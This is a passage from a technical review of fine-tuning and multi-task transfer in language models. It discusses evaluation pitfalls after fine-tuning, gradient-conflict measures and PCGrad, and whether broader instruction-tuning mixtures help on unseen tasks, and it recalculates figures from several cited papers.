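| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

Goel and colleagues call the losses after control training negligible, but these scores fell by 10 to 16 points in three of the models. They also call the helpful data benign, although they prompted for "boundary-crossing" responses when generating it. Their experiments with existing datasets are therefore better evidence that ordinary data can do this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 conversations about emotional experiences or 3,000 customer-service exchanges. PrivacyLens scores fell by 17 to 24 percent of their original value, compared with less than 2 percent after training on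 GSM8K.

The same conversation-trained models changed by at most 2 percent on AgentHarm, a held-out test of harmful requests to AI agents, and did as well as before or better on CommonSenseQA, a held-out test of everyday knowledge. Held-out tests are therefore not enough if none of them covers the behavior that changed.

The size of the effect may depend on the form of the question. In PrivacyLens, the models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether sharing was acceptable, and refusals to share counted as correct. A model that had only learned to prefer "Yes" would score close to zero. On a second benchmark, where the models wrote whole messages using stored facts about a user, the helpful data lowered scores by only about 15 percent on average. That drop is still evidence of a real change because it does not depend on a yes-or-no answer.

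Some losses from fine-tuning are easier to see when a model is asked about something outside its training task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* includes models fine-tuned to answer questions about nutrition. When a query was not about food, the original Qwen3-8B acknowledged this 99.6% of the time, and the fine-tuned version did so 10.7% of the time. A test made up only of food questions could not have detected this change. The paper also reports an average drop of 33.2 points across its tests of general abilities.

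### How held-out tests mislead

The solved example in a one-shot test can cause a model to fail. T0 was fine-tuned only on inputs without examples, and it did well on held-out tasks in the same format. In later preliminary experiments, its performance got worse as researchers added more solved examples to the input, probably because it had never seen such inputs during fine-tuning. A one-shot test would therefore underestimate T0's skill at the task, but it would also reveal that T0 can no longer use examples, which a zero-shot test can't show.

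When a model's starting score is very low, the test can't reveal much damage from fine-tuning. The pretrained mT5 scored 3.97 BLEU on German, so it could lose at most four points but gain many more. T5.1.1 XXL, trained on English, scored 0.13, so fine-tuning could not have visibly lowered its score. PaLM's drop from 23.85 to 3.77 is far more informative because PaLM could translate to begin with.

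A held-out task can also be very similar to a training task, as CB is to RTE and English-German translation is to English-French. The average score on held-out tasks therefore depends heavily on how many similar and how many different tasks the researchers included.

Sometimes a model has already been trained on the test data. Wang and colleagues left out FLAN-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks, because that collection included their evaluation datasets. Pretraining text is harder to check. If it contains the test questions and their answers, a drop in score after fine-tuning may mean that the model has lost some memorized answers rather than a general skill.

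Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found overlap of this kind in their own fine-tuning data. They trained Qwen, GPT-OSS and Nemotron models to reason in Greek, and 175 of the 450 questions in their logic test shared a run of 13 words with the training pool. Removing those questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, enough to change a ranking. Their search would not have found paraphrases.

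Their scoring program caused a different error. It took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response as the answer, so models that gave the right letter and then explained why the other options were wrong were marked wrong. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. The advantage disappeared when the program read the requested answer line instead.

A single training run is also a weak basis for comparison. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Qwen configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the worst run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so missing answer lines seem to explain much of the difference.

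To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With their estimate of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point difference requires about 11 runs per method and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, and it need not apply to other models. Differences of a point or two between Wang and colleagues' single runs could therefore easily be noise. The 18-point gap on German is much less likely to be.

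When to stop training can matter as much as which method to use. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on the training task. When Ruan and colleagues chose a LoRA model by its accuracy on problems like those in training, they picked the one from the ninth pass through the training data. When they chose by perplexity, they picked the one from the second pass, which scored 1.3 points lower on GSM8K and MATH but 2.7 points higher on tests less similar to the training problems. Choosing by perplexity brought no such benefit with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, so it is not a reliable rule.

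### Separating lost format from lost skill

A model can stop producing something long before it loses the ability to interpret it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol has several equivalent spellings, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the spellings. The models soon almost stopped writing the missing spellings. But when those spellings appeared in the input, the models still treated them as equivalent and predicted the next symbol correctly. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training, as random changes to the parameters built up.

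Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a transformer trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. Their results suggest testing a skill in a form that does not require the output the model has stopped producing. They also suggest that the skill itself may be lost after very long fine-tuning.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a test of this kind. Twelve of their fine-tuned models all did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, which looked like forgetting. When the researchers repeated 300 of the questions and asked for only a letter, the fine-tuned models led by 1.7 points. That lead is only about five questions, but there was no longer any sign of a loss. More training runs would not have exposed the error, since the deficit had appeared in every run. The letter-only format did not work for logic questions, on which even the original model dropped to 29.6%,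 below the 33% expected from guessing.

Counting how each answer changed also helps. To find out why solved examples raise scores, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, sorted the outputs of four models into three groups: answers outside the permitted set, permitted answers in a form that the program could not read, and permitted answers that it could read. On nine classification datasets, examples consistently helped the models give permitted, readable answers. They helped much less with telling the classes apart, because many right answers became wrong while others improved.

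The same count works for a model before and after fine-tuning. With $N$ questions, the change in accuracy is exactly

$$\Delta = \frac{a - b}{N} + \frac{c - d}{N}$$

where $a$ is the number of unreadable or unpermitted answers that became readable and right, and $b$ is the number of right answers that became unreadable or unpermitted. Among answers that were readable both times, $c$ went from wrong to right and $d$ from right to wrong. Suppose a model drops from 70 to 37 right answers out of 100, with $a = 0$, $b = 30$, $c = 2$ and $d = 5$ (invented numbers). Then 30 of the 33 lost points come from answers that the program no longer accepts. The count does not show whether the model still knows those 30 answers, so they need a second test.

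A short procedure follows from these results:

1. Choose held-out tasks on which the original model scores well above zero and above guessing. Include some that resemble the training tasks and some that do not, report them separately, and search the available training data for the test questions.
2. Fine-tune with several seeds. Give the original and fine-tuned models the same questions with zero, one and four solved examples. If a model does well without examples and worse with them, as T0 did, it has trouble using examples rather than performing the task.
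3. Save the full outputs, sort them into Long and colleagues' three groups, and calculate the two parts of the change in accuracy. Give the number of test questions beside every percentage.
4. Score the outputs again with a more lenient rule, applied to both models. Points that return at this step were lost to the scoring program or to small changes in form.
5. Ask the remaining questions in a form that needs no free writing, such as choosing a letter or comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. First check that the original model can handle this form. If the fine-tuned model now matches it, the skill has survived.
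6. If the gap remains, use Zheng and colleagues' retraining test on both models, with half of the test questions for training and half for comparison. This is also a second test of transfer. A quick recovery suggests that the model had kept the skill, provided that the training half does not contain the answers to the other half.

For the mT5 model trained on RTE and French, step 4 would include comparing its answers to German requests with French reference translations. Step 5 would test whether it picks a correct German translation over one with a changed meaning. If it did well on both, its 0.88 BLEU on German would be low because it answered in the wrong language. If it did no better than chance in step 5 while the pretrained model did well, fine-tuning would have damaged its ability in German.

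## Do conflicting gradients explain negative transfer?

Testing after fine-tuning can show that a task mixture hurt performance on a task, but not which updates caused the drop. Many researchers look for the cause in the gradients, on the view that negative transfer builds up over many steps at which the tasks' gradients conflict.

### Measuring conflict

Let $g_k$ be the gradient of task $k$'s loss. Strictly speaking, it points toward higher loss and training moves the opposite way, but this does not affect comparisons between tasks. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ on task 2 alone, task 1's loss changes by about

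$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

The step helps task 1 if the dot product of the gradients is positive and hurts it if the dot product is negative. Dividing the dot product by both gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity.

Mueller and colleagues combine the cosines of all $K$ tasks into one measure of directional conflict. They scale every gradient to length 1, average them and square the length of the average:

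$$C_{dir} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k \rVert} \right\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{K}$$

If two tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, their cosine is −0.6. The average gradient is (0.2, 0.4), whose squared length is 0.2, so $C_{dir}$ is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. In general, $C_{dir}$ is $(K-1)/K$ times the average cosine between pairs of tasks. Despite the name, a higher value means less conflict.

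Gradients can also differ in size, so that one task dominates the update. For this, Mueller and colleagues use

$$C_{mg} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\lVert g_k\rVert^2 - \lVert g_{MT}\rVert^2\right)^2$$

where $g_{MT}$ is the sum of the task gradients. They then divide by the square of the average gradient norm, so that models with larger losses do not automatically appear to have more conflict. They describe $C_{mg}$ as the variance of the gradients' magnitudes, but the formula does not quite match that description. In the example, both gradients have length 1, so the variance is zero. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), with a squared length of 0.8, and the formula gives 0.04. Either the formula is loosely written or the measure also picks up differences in direction.

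### What PCGrad does to an update

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative. Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

It does the same to $g_2$, using the original $g_1$, and then adds the results. If the cosine is zero or positive, it changes neither gradient. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (0.64, 0.48) and (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). Their sum, (0.64, 1.28), points in the same direction as the plain sum, (0.4, 0.8), so PCGrad only makes the step 1.6 times as long.

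The result is different when one gradient is much longer. The table also shows a case where the second gradient is ten times as long. The last two columns give the change in each task's loss per unit of step size, for very small steps.

| Second gradient | Method | Combined gradient | Task 1's loss | Task 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | PCGrad | (0.64, 1.28) | −0.64 | −0.64 |
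| (−6, 8) | Plain sum | (−5, 8) | +5 | −94 |
| (−6, 8) | PCGrad | (0.64, 8.48) | −0.64 | −64 |

When the two gradients are equally long, following their plain sum lowers both losses even though their cosine is −0.6. Task 1 gets worse only if task 2's gradient is more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as long as its own. PCGrad then keeps task 1 from getting worse, but task 2 improves more slowly than it would with the plain sum.

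Yu and colleagues expect conflict between gradients to cause harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and high curvature, a combination they call the "tragic triad". High curvature means the gradients change quickly along the step, so a step of realistic size helps the task with the larger gradient less, and hurts the other more, than expected from the gradients at its start. They prove that one PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than a plain gradient step if all three conditions are strong enough and the step is large enough.

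This guarantee applies only when the step size is at least $2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the limit on how quickly the gradient can change. The paper's proof that PCGrad converges for two convex losses assumes a step size of at most $1/\beta$, so the two results never apply at the same time. PCGrad may still work outside these conditions, but the evidence for it is then experimental.

### Separate heads, separate decoders and one shared model

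Mueller and colleagues trained three versions of a small T5 model to test whether sharing every parameter increases conflict. The first had a shared encoder and a separate output head for each task. The second gave each task its own copy of T5's decoder. The third shared everything and identified the tasks with fixed tags. They trained each version on GLUE and on DecaNLP, a more varied benchmark that presents its tasks as questions.

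The tables show how much each score changed when the model trained on all the tasks instead of one, averaged over three runs:

| GLUE task | Separate heads | Separate decoders | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | −5.93 | −7.64 | −1.16 |
| SST | −0.31 | −0.33 | +0.27 |
| MRPC | +1.80 | +1.70 | +2.29 |
| STS-B | +0.12 | −2.19 | +3.65 |
| QQP | −0.80 | −1.92 | −1.32 |
| MNLI | −2.13 | −3.16 | −1.62 |
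| MNLI-mm | −2.28 | −3.13 | −1.54 |
| QNLI | −2.12 | −2.15 | −0.57 |
| RTE | +3.73 | +6.37 | +9.14 |
| Average | −0.88 | −1.38 | +1.02 |

| DecaNLP task | Separate heads | Separate decoders | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | +2.18 | +1.92 | +0.64 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | +0.75 | +1.04 | +0.02 |
| English-German translation | −1.78 | −0.69 | −1.33 |
| News summaries | −0.74 | −0.28 | −0.62 |
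| Questions into database queries | −3.03 | −1.74 | −2.13 |
| Answers from a passage (SQuAD) | +0.72 | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| Who did what to whom (QA-SRL) | +2.73 | −0.55 | +10.40 |
| Relations between entities (QA-ZRE) | +10.94 | +8.14 | +11.90 |
| What a pronoun refers to | +2.97 | +4.47 | +20.24 |
| Average | +1.64 | +1.32 | +4.32 |

Whether scores rose or fell depended more on the task than on the design. In the fully shared model, the RTE score rose from 59.33 to 68.47, while translation fell from 23.74 to 22.41 BLEU. RTE scores also rose in the other two designs, and scores for translation, summarization and database queries fell in all three. On GLUE, scores for the three largest datasets (QQP, MNLI and QNLI) always fell slightly. Those drops may not come from interference, because the mixture models trained for no more steps than the single-task models and may have seen fewer examples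 of each task.

### The average loss on GLUE

Mueller and colleagues write that multi-task training reduced performance on GLUE by nearly 2.5% in both the separate-head and text-to-text settings. That figure rests on the same mismatched text-to-text average as the comparison of prompts, and the averages for separate heads do not match their scores either:

| Benchmark and design | Single-task average, printed | Single-task average, recalculated | Multi-task average |
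|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, separate heads | 78.06 | 77.08 | 76.20 |
| GLUE, text-to-text | 77.55 | 74.53 | 75.55 |
| DecaNLP, separate heads | 53.41 | 57.32 | 58.96 |
| DecaNLP, text-to-text | 56.13 | 56.13 | 60.45 |

Mueller and colleagues repeat both the averages and the 2.5% claim in the published version (Findings of EMNLP 2022). If the individual scores are correct and the averages are not, the model with separate heads lost only about 1.1%. The text-to-text model gained about 1.4%, so the claim of an average loss is wrong for that model.

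The corrected averages also weaken the paper's conclusion that the two designs transfer similarly, since the fully shared text-to-text model gained more on both benchmarks. But that lead depends on very few tasks. The shared model's entire gain on GLUE comes from RTE, because the changes on the other eight measures add up to zero. On DecaNLP, leaving out the pronoun task reduces the gains to 2.3 points for the shared model and 1.5 for separate heads.

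Results are similar with the larger T5-Base model, averaged over five runs. Based on the individual scores, mixing lowered the separate-head model's average by 0.1 points and raised the text-to-text model's by 1.6.

### What the conflict measures showed

Mueller and colleagues measured conflict only in the encoder, which has the same structure in all three designs. In each design, directional conflict was noisy at first, then grew slowly and settled. The plotted values of $C_{dir}$ lie roughly between 0.30 and 0.55 on GLUE (average cosines of about 0.34 to 0.63) and between 0.32 and 0.40 on DecaNLP (about 0.36 to 0.45). The tasks' gradients therefore agreed more than they disagreed on average, even in mixtures where several tasks lost performance. Some pairs may still have had negative cosines, which an average can hide.

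Magnitude conflict varied more. On GLUE, it was lower with separate heads than in the text-to-text models early in training, but the difference faded. On DecaNLP, it was higher with separate heads, and the difference grew. These differences did not correspond to differences in transfer. When the researchers varied the prompts, the model without prompts had slightly less directional conflict late in training but the worst results.

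Neither measure could have identified which tasks would suffer negative transfer, because each produces one number for the whole mixture. Identifying them requires a per-task measure, which the same researchers used in a follow-up study.

### Following a task through training

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, tested models with a shared encoder and separate heads, mostly on image tasks but also on GLUE. They compared single-task and multi-task models when both had the same training loss on a task. If gradient conflict does harm by preventing a model from fitting its training data, the two should do equally well on new examples.

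Conflicting gradients did not explain negative transfer in these experiments. In one, a model learned to classify 25,000 pictures of clothing alongside a second set of pictures with either correct or shuffled labels. Correct labels in the second set improved clothing classification, and shuffled labels worsened it. Both effects appeared when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and persisted for the rest of training. In the other settings too, large improvements and declines in task performance emerged early. Multi-task models generally finished with a higher training loss, but this happened on tasks where performance improved as well as on tasks where it declined.

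The researchers then tested three other properties that earlier work had linked to performance on new data. The first was sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The second was how well the gradients of individual examples agree. The third was the size of the Fisher information, a measure of the model's sensitivity to its parameters, early in training. None of them separated the tasks that gained from those that lost. For example, on CIFAR-100, an image dataset divided into 20 tasks, multi-task training led to sharper solutions both for fruits and vegetables, which lost 8.8 points, and for large herbivores, which gained 3.9.

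Finally, Mueller and colleagues chose three CIFAR-100 tasks as targets and trained each with many random sets of other tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They measured the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the combined gradient. Lower similarity, meaning more conflict, went with a sharper solution, less agreement between examples and higher Fisher information, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.83 in absolute value. Conflict therefore predicted some properties of training, but it did not predict lower accuracy on new images. For flowers and one group of vehicles, the correlations with accuracy were about 0.2 in absolute value and not statistically significant. For fish, the correlation was 0.76 in absolute value, but models with more conflict were more accurate, contrary to the conflict theory.

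This measure also depends on the number of tasks, which makes the fish result less surprising. If $K$ gradients have equal length and are all perpendicular, so that no task helps or hurts another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with their sum. This cosine is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for 20, close to the range in the experiment. Larger mixtures therefore appear to have more conflict, and they also contain more images to learn from. A cleaner test would hold the number of tasks fixed.

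### Does removing conflict help?

If conflicting gradients cause negative transfer, methods that remove the conflict should outperform training on a weighted sum of the losses. Yu and colleagues reported substantial gains from one such method, PCGrad, on image classification, scene understanding and robot control. Two studies from 2022 repeated such comparisons with more carefully tuned baselines.

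*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with an unweighted sum of the task losses. No method consistently beat the sum on three image benchmarks and a set of robot-control tasks. On CelebA, where the model predicts 40 attributes of a face, PCGrad took roughly 35 times as long as the sum per pass through the data because it computes a full gradient for each task.

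They also proved that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses at every step. In the unequal example above, its update is $7g_1 + 1.06g_2$, so at that step it gives task 1 about 6.6 times the weight of task 2. With more than two tasks, the weights are partly random, because PCGrad handles the tasks in random order.

Two further results count against conflict as the main problem. Without any regularization (techniques that limit overfitting), training on the plain sum of the task losses quickly drove each CelebA task's training loss toward its minimum, so the tasks were not preventing one another from being learned. Another method, GradDrop, randomly drops either the positive or the negative gradients for a parameter when the tasks' gradients have opposite signs. Kurin and colleagues closely matched its CelebA results by dropping gradients regardless of sign. They suggest that these methods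 help, when they do, by reducing overfitting.

The evidence closest to language models comes from Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*. They trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, and kept the models small, at about 120 million parameters, to make the tasks compete. For each language pair, they trained 54 ordinary models, with nine shares of French and six learning rates, and plotted the best combinations of French and Chinese loss. PCGrad and the other specialized methods all had results on the same curve. In most runs, their task weights barely changed during training.

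For Romanian and French, which had 610,000 and 41 million training examples, one unequal fixed split did better on both languages than any specialized method. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. An ordinary model with four times as many layers trained at about the same speed as the small model with separate gradients, and it did better whatever the relative importance of the two languages.

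Xin and colleagues think poorly tuned baselines explain many earlier successes. Published error rates on CelebA for the plain sum of task losses range from 8.71% to 9.99%. When Xin and colleagues tuned three methods themselves, the results differed by only 0.3 points. In a simulation of typical tuning, the choice of learning rates to try caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed.

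Tasks did interfere in the French-Chinese experiment, where the best models for French were not the best for Chinese. However, removing the conflict from individual updates did not improve this trade-off. Neither study fine-tuned a pretrained language model on tasks as different as entailment and translation, so the methods might still help in that setting.

### Overlap between important components

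Newer work looks at which parts of the network two tasks use. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes four models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on one task at a time. The tasks are sentiment classification, question answering and English-French translation, with two datasets for each.

To find the important components, the researchers hide the key words in an input, such as the answer in a passage, and measure how the model's internal activity changes. They multiply that change by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer, which estimates how much each connection matters. They keep the components joined by the 400 strongest connections. Disrupting these connections lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random ones.

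The study reports that fine-tuning on one task damaged an unlike task more when more of the two tasks' important components overlapped. Across 24 such pairs, the correlation was 0.5 for GPT-2 Small. Rank correlations calculated from the published figures for the same pairs are about 0.6 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B, but about −0.2 for Llama-2-7B, although the paper reports a positive correlation for that model too. Llama-2-7B's largest loss, 88% on a translation dataset after training on SQuAD, was in the pair with the least overlap (3.5%), while the pair with the most overlap (46.75%) had a loss of 2.2%.

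In Llama-3.2-1B, the training task mattered much more for negative transfer than overlap did. Training on sentiment lowered scores on question answering and translation by an average of 81%, while scores for the other pairs of unlike tasks fell by an average of 11%. Average overlap was nearly the same in the two groups, at 29% and 28%. Sentiment data have one-word answers, so format specialization could explain much of the difference in score losses.

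Overlap also doesn't indicate whether one task will help or hurt another. In the same model, SQuAD and CoQA, another question-answering dataset, overlapped by 31%, and training on SQuAD roughly tripled the CoQA score. SST and a translation dataset overlapped by 30%, and training on SST cut the translation score by 92%.

The study's stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers froze the components that two unlike tasks shared and fine-tuned everything else on one of the tasks. Compared with full fine-tuning, this improved the other task's score in all nine tests on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, by between 2.05% and 84.34%. Changes to the shared components therefore probably cause some of the damage.

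Freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change, so the test does not show that overlap is what matters. The paper does not report what happens when an equal number of random components are frozen, or how well the partly frozen models learned the training task. The percentages are also relative to the damaged score. If a score had fallen to a tenth of its original value, an 84% improvement would raise it to only 18% of that value.

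### What gradient measures can predict

A gradient is accurate for a very small step, so a developer can use it to estimate whether the next update will raise another task's training loss and whether one task is about to dominate the others. Over a longer period, high conflict between gradients is a sign that training will probably reach a sharper solution.

Negative transfer means a lower score on new examples after thousands of training steps. Gradients change throughout training, an early drop in performance may be temporary, and two models with the same training loss can score differently on new examples. No measure of conflict in these studies reliably predicted which tasks would do worse. The freezing test suggests that some of the harm occurs in shared parts of the network, but knowing which parts tasks share is not enough to predict whether they will help each other.

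Gradients from the training tasks are even less informative about held-out tasks. In Wang and colleagues' mixture of RTE and French, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients would not have involved German. To estimate the effect on German, a developer would need German examples and a gradient computed on them. That gradient would still be based on the probability of each correct German word given the correct words before it, but the fine-tuned model may have gone wrong at the first word by starting in French.

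## Does adding more training tasks help with unseen ones?

When a model trains on a mixture of hundreds of tasks, a narrow habit such as always answering in French would rarely lower the overall loss. Four studies from 2021 and 2022 found that broader mixtures raised scores on unseen tasks, but the studies differed in how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation and entailment, and counted a dataset as unseen only if its model, FLAN, had trained on nothing from that group. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks with written instructions and used them to train T5 models called Tk-Instruct. It held out whole categories and dropped any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues,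 2022) merged eight collections and tested new categories separately from new tasks in familiar categories. *ExT5* (Aribandi, Tay and colleagues, 2021) added supervised tasks to pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on each test task.

| Model | What varied | Main test | Closest training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 137B | 1 to 7 groups of datasets | Entailment, commonsense and factual questions, zero-shot | Other groups only |
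| Tk-Instruct, 3B | Up to 757 tasks | 119 English tasks, with instructions and two solved examples | Other categories only |
| OPT-IML, 30B | 16 to 1,024 tasks | Held-out tasks, zero-shot and five-shot | Other categories, or other tasks in the same category |
| ExT5-Base | 30 to 107 tasks | SuperGLUE, after fine-tuning on it | SuperGLUE itself, in the full mixture |

### The evidence for breadth

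The FLAN researchers held out three groups of tasks from training and added seven others one at a time, starting with the largest. The average score on the held-out groups rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not leveled off by the seventh group. They tried only one order, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the number of groups and how much from the particular groups added. Training on four datasets per group instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average.

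In Tk-Instruct, the held-out score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 ROUGE-L after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after training on all 757. For $n$ tasks, these two scores imply

$$\text{score}(n) \approx 48.4 + 2.3\,\log_2\frac{n}{128}$$

or about 2.3 points for each doubling. If the trend continued, the next 2.3 points would require another 757 tasks. More examples of the same tasks helped much less, with performance leveling off at 64 examples per task.

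Iyer and colleagues compared models trained on nested sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks. Training on more tasks improved scores on unseen tasks, both in new categories, such as word analogies, and in familiar ones, but did not change scores on the training tasks. When they increased the number of categories from 4 to 93, zero-shot scores on held-out tasks rose, but five-shot scores tended to fall. The four largest categories already contained 673 tasks, which may explain why adding more categories had mixed effects.

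ExT5 is weaker evidence about unseen tasks because it was tested on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks that is part of its full training mixture. The base model scored 76.1 without supervised tasks in pretraining, 77.0 on average with 55 random tasks and 79.9 with all 107. Larger random sets probably contained more of the test tasks. The 107-task model also appears to have trained for about twice as many steps, with larger batches.

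Aribandi and colleagues also fine-tuned ExT5 on tasks outside the mixture, with uneven results. The base model's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions rose from 26.5% to 36.4%, but its English-German translation score barely changed, from 28.30 to 28.32 BLEU. The mixture contained many question-answering tasks and nothing similar to translation.

### How much of the gain is learning to handle prompts?

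An untuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2 ROUGE-L on the 119 held-out tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Copying the answer from one of the solved examples in the input scored 28.5. The 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, but much of that gain probably came from learning to use instructions and examples in the first place. T5 models fine-tuned directly on the test tasks scored 74.3.

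T0, which had trained on dozens of datasets, scored only 32.3. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspect that its training prompts were too different in style from theirs. T0 had also never trained on inputs with solved examples, which this test included. Tk-Instruct showed a similar limit. A version trained only on task definitions scored 45.0 when tested with definitions but 36.4 when tested with two examples and no definition. A version trained only on examples dropped from 49.3 to 22.4 when tested with only a definition. Training on both definitions and examples largely avoided the problem.

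A model's ability before tuning may also explain why instruction tuning helps some small models and harms others. It improved held-out scores for FLAN models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. The FLAN researchers suggest that the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Yet T5-Large, with fewer than a billion parameters, scored 48.0 on the *Super-NaturalInstructions* test after training on 757 tasks, well above the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5. Untuned T5 could barely follow these prompts, so its scores had little room to fall, whereas small decoder-only models may have started with more ability.

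Even the largest FLAN model improved on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks written as unfinished sentences or paragraphs. Those tasks already resemble pretraining, so instructions add little.

### Can one well-chosen task do better?

In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained 296 "experts", each on a single prompt from one of 36 datasets. Each expert was an adapter, a set of small extra layers attached to a frozen 3-billion-parameter T5. They compared the experts with T0-3B, a T0 model of the same size trained on nearly the same datasets together. This is sometimes described as a comparison of one task against more than 300, a figure that counts every prompt as a task.

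Seven of the 296 experts had a higher average accuracy than T0-3B on 11 held-out datasets. The best one had trained on Cosmos QA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and averaged 54.63% against T0-3B's 51.43%. The lead came entirely from three datasets that ask for the most plausible continuation or cause:

| Held-out datasets | T0-3B | Cosmos QA expert | Difference |
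|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.13 | 89.63 | +14.50 |
| HellaSwag | 27.18 | 43.77 | +16.59 |
| StoryCloze | 84.91 | 97.06 | +12.15 |
| Average of the other eight | 47.31 | 46.30 | −1.01 |
| Average of all 11 | 51.43 | 54.63 | +3.20 |

These three datasets are similar to Cosmos QA, so the result supports training on a related task more than training on a single task in general. On RTE, the expert scored 49.53%, no better than guessing.

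Jang and colleagues identified the best expert by its accuracy on the same 11 datasets. A user with a new task and no labeled examples could not choose an expert this way, and a random pick would have only a 2.4% chance of being one of the seven successful experts. The researchers also tested the Cosmos QA expert on 13 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark, which they had not used to choose it. It averaged 48.13%, compared with 46.84% for T0-3B, but scored higher on only six of the 13 tasks.

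They also tried a selection method that needs no labels. It takes 32 inputs from the new task, finds the most similar stored training example for each, and uses the expert whose examples are matched most often. This method scored 2.05 points above T0-3B on the 11 classification datasets but 5.37 points below it on eight tasks that require written answers. Picking the best expert for each classification dataset from its test scores would have raised the lead to 11.94 points, but that figure is probably too optimistic because the best of 296 scores on a small test is partly luck.

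The scoring method also favored the experts. On the classification datasets, Jang and colleagues scored the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability, so an expert could not lose points for answering in its training task's format. On the eight written tasks, an expert trained to summarize dialogues beat T0-3B by 6.83 points, but the researchers had again chosen it by its test scores, and one dataset accounted for three quarters of the lead. The same expert scored 9.15 points below T0-3B on the 11 classification datasets.

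Training on a set of related tasks is a less extreme alternative to training on a single task. *Exploring the Role of Task Transferability in Large-Scale Multi-Task Learning*, a NAACL 2022 paper, used 29 training tasks and 12 target tasks. In its experiments, larger mixtures were better on average, but when the targets were known in advance, a smaller set of related tasks was competitive and took less compute.

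Selection is harder when the goal is a generally capable model. Aribandi and colleagues chose 48 tasks from the families that had most helped other families in fine-tuning experiments. Pretraining with this set gave a SuperGLUE score of 76.4, slightly below the average for 55 random tasks. In contrast, when Iyer and colleagues replaced 1% of OPT-IML's mixture with questions answered through written reasoning, the model improved on held-out reasoning tasks and several other held-out categories, including word analogies.

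### Better in-context learning, worse fine-tuning

All but one of these studies mainly measured whether a model could perform a new task from its prompt. A model can also adapt to a new task by training on a few examples, and fine-tuning on more tasks beforehand may affect this ability differently. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tested both abilities in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*.

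They fine-tuned T5-Large on 619 English tasks from the *Super-NaturalInstructions* collection and held out 93 tasks from 11 other categories, including title generation, pronoun resolution and word analogies. Training lasted about 300,000 steps, with three solved examples in each input. For each held-out task they then ran two tests:

- In-context learning: the model receives three solved examples in its input.
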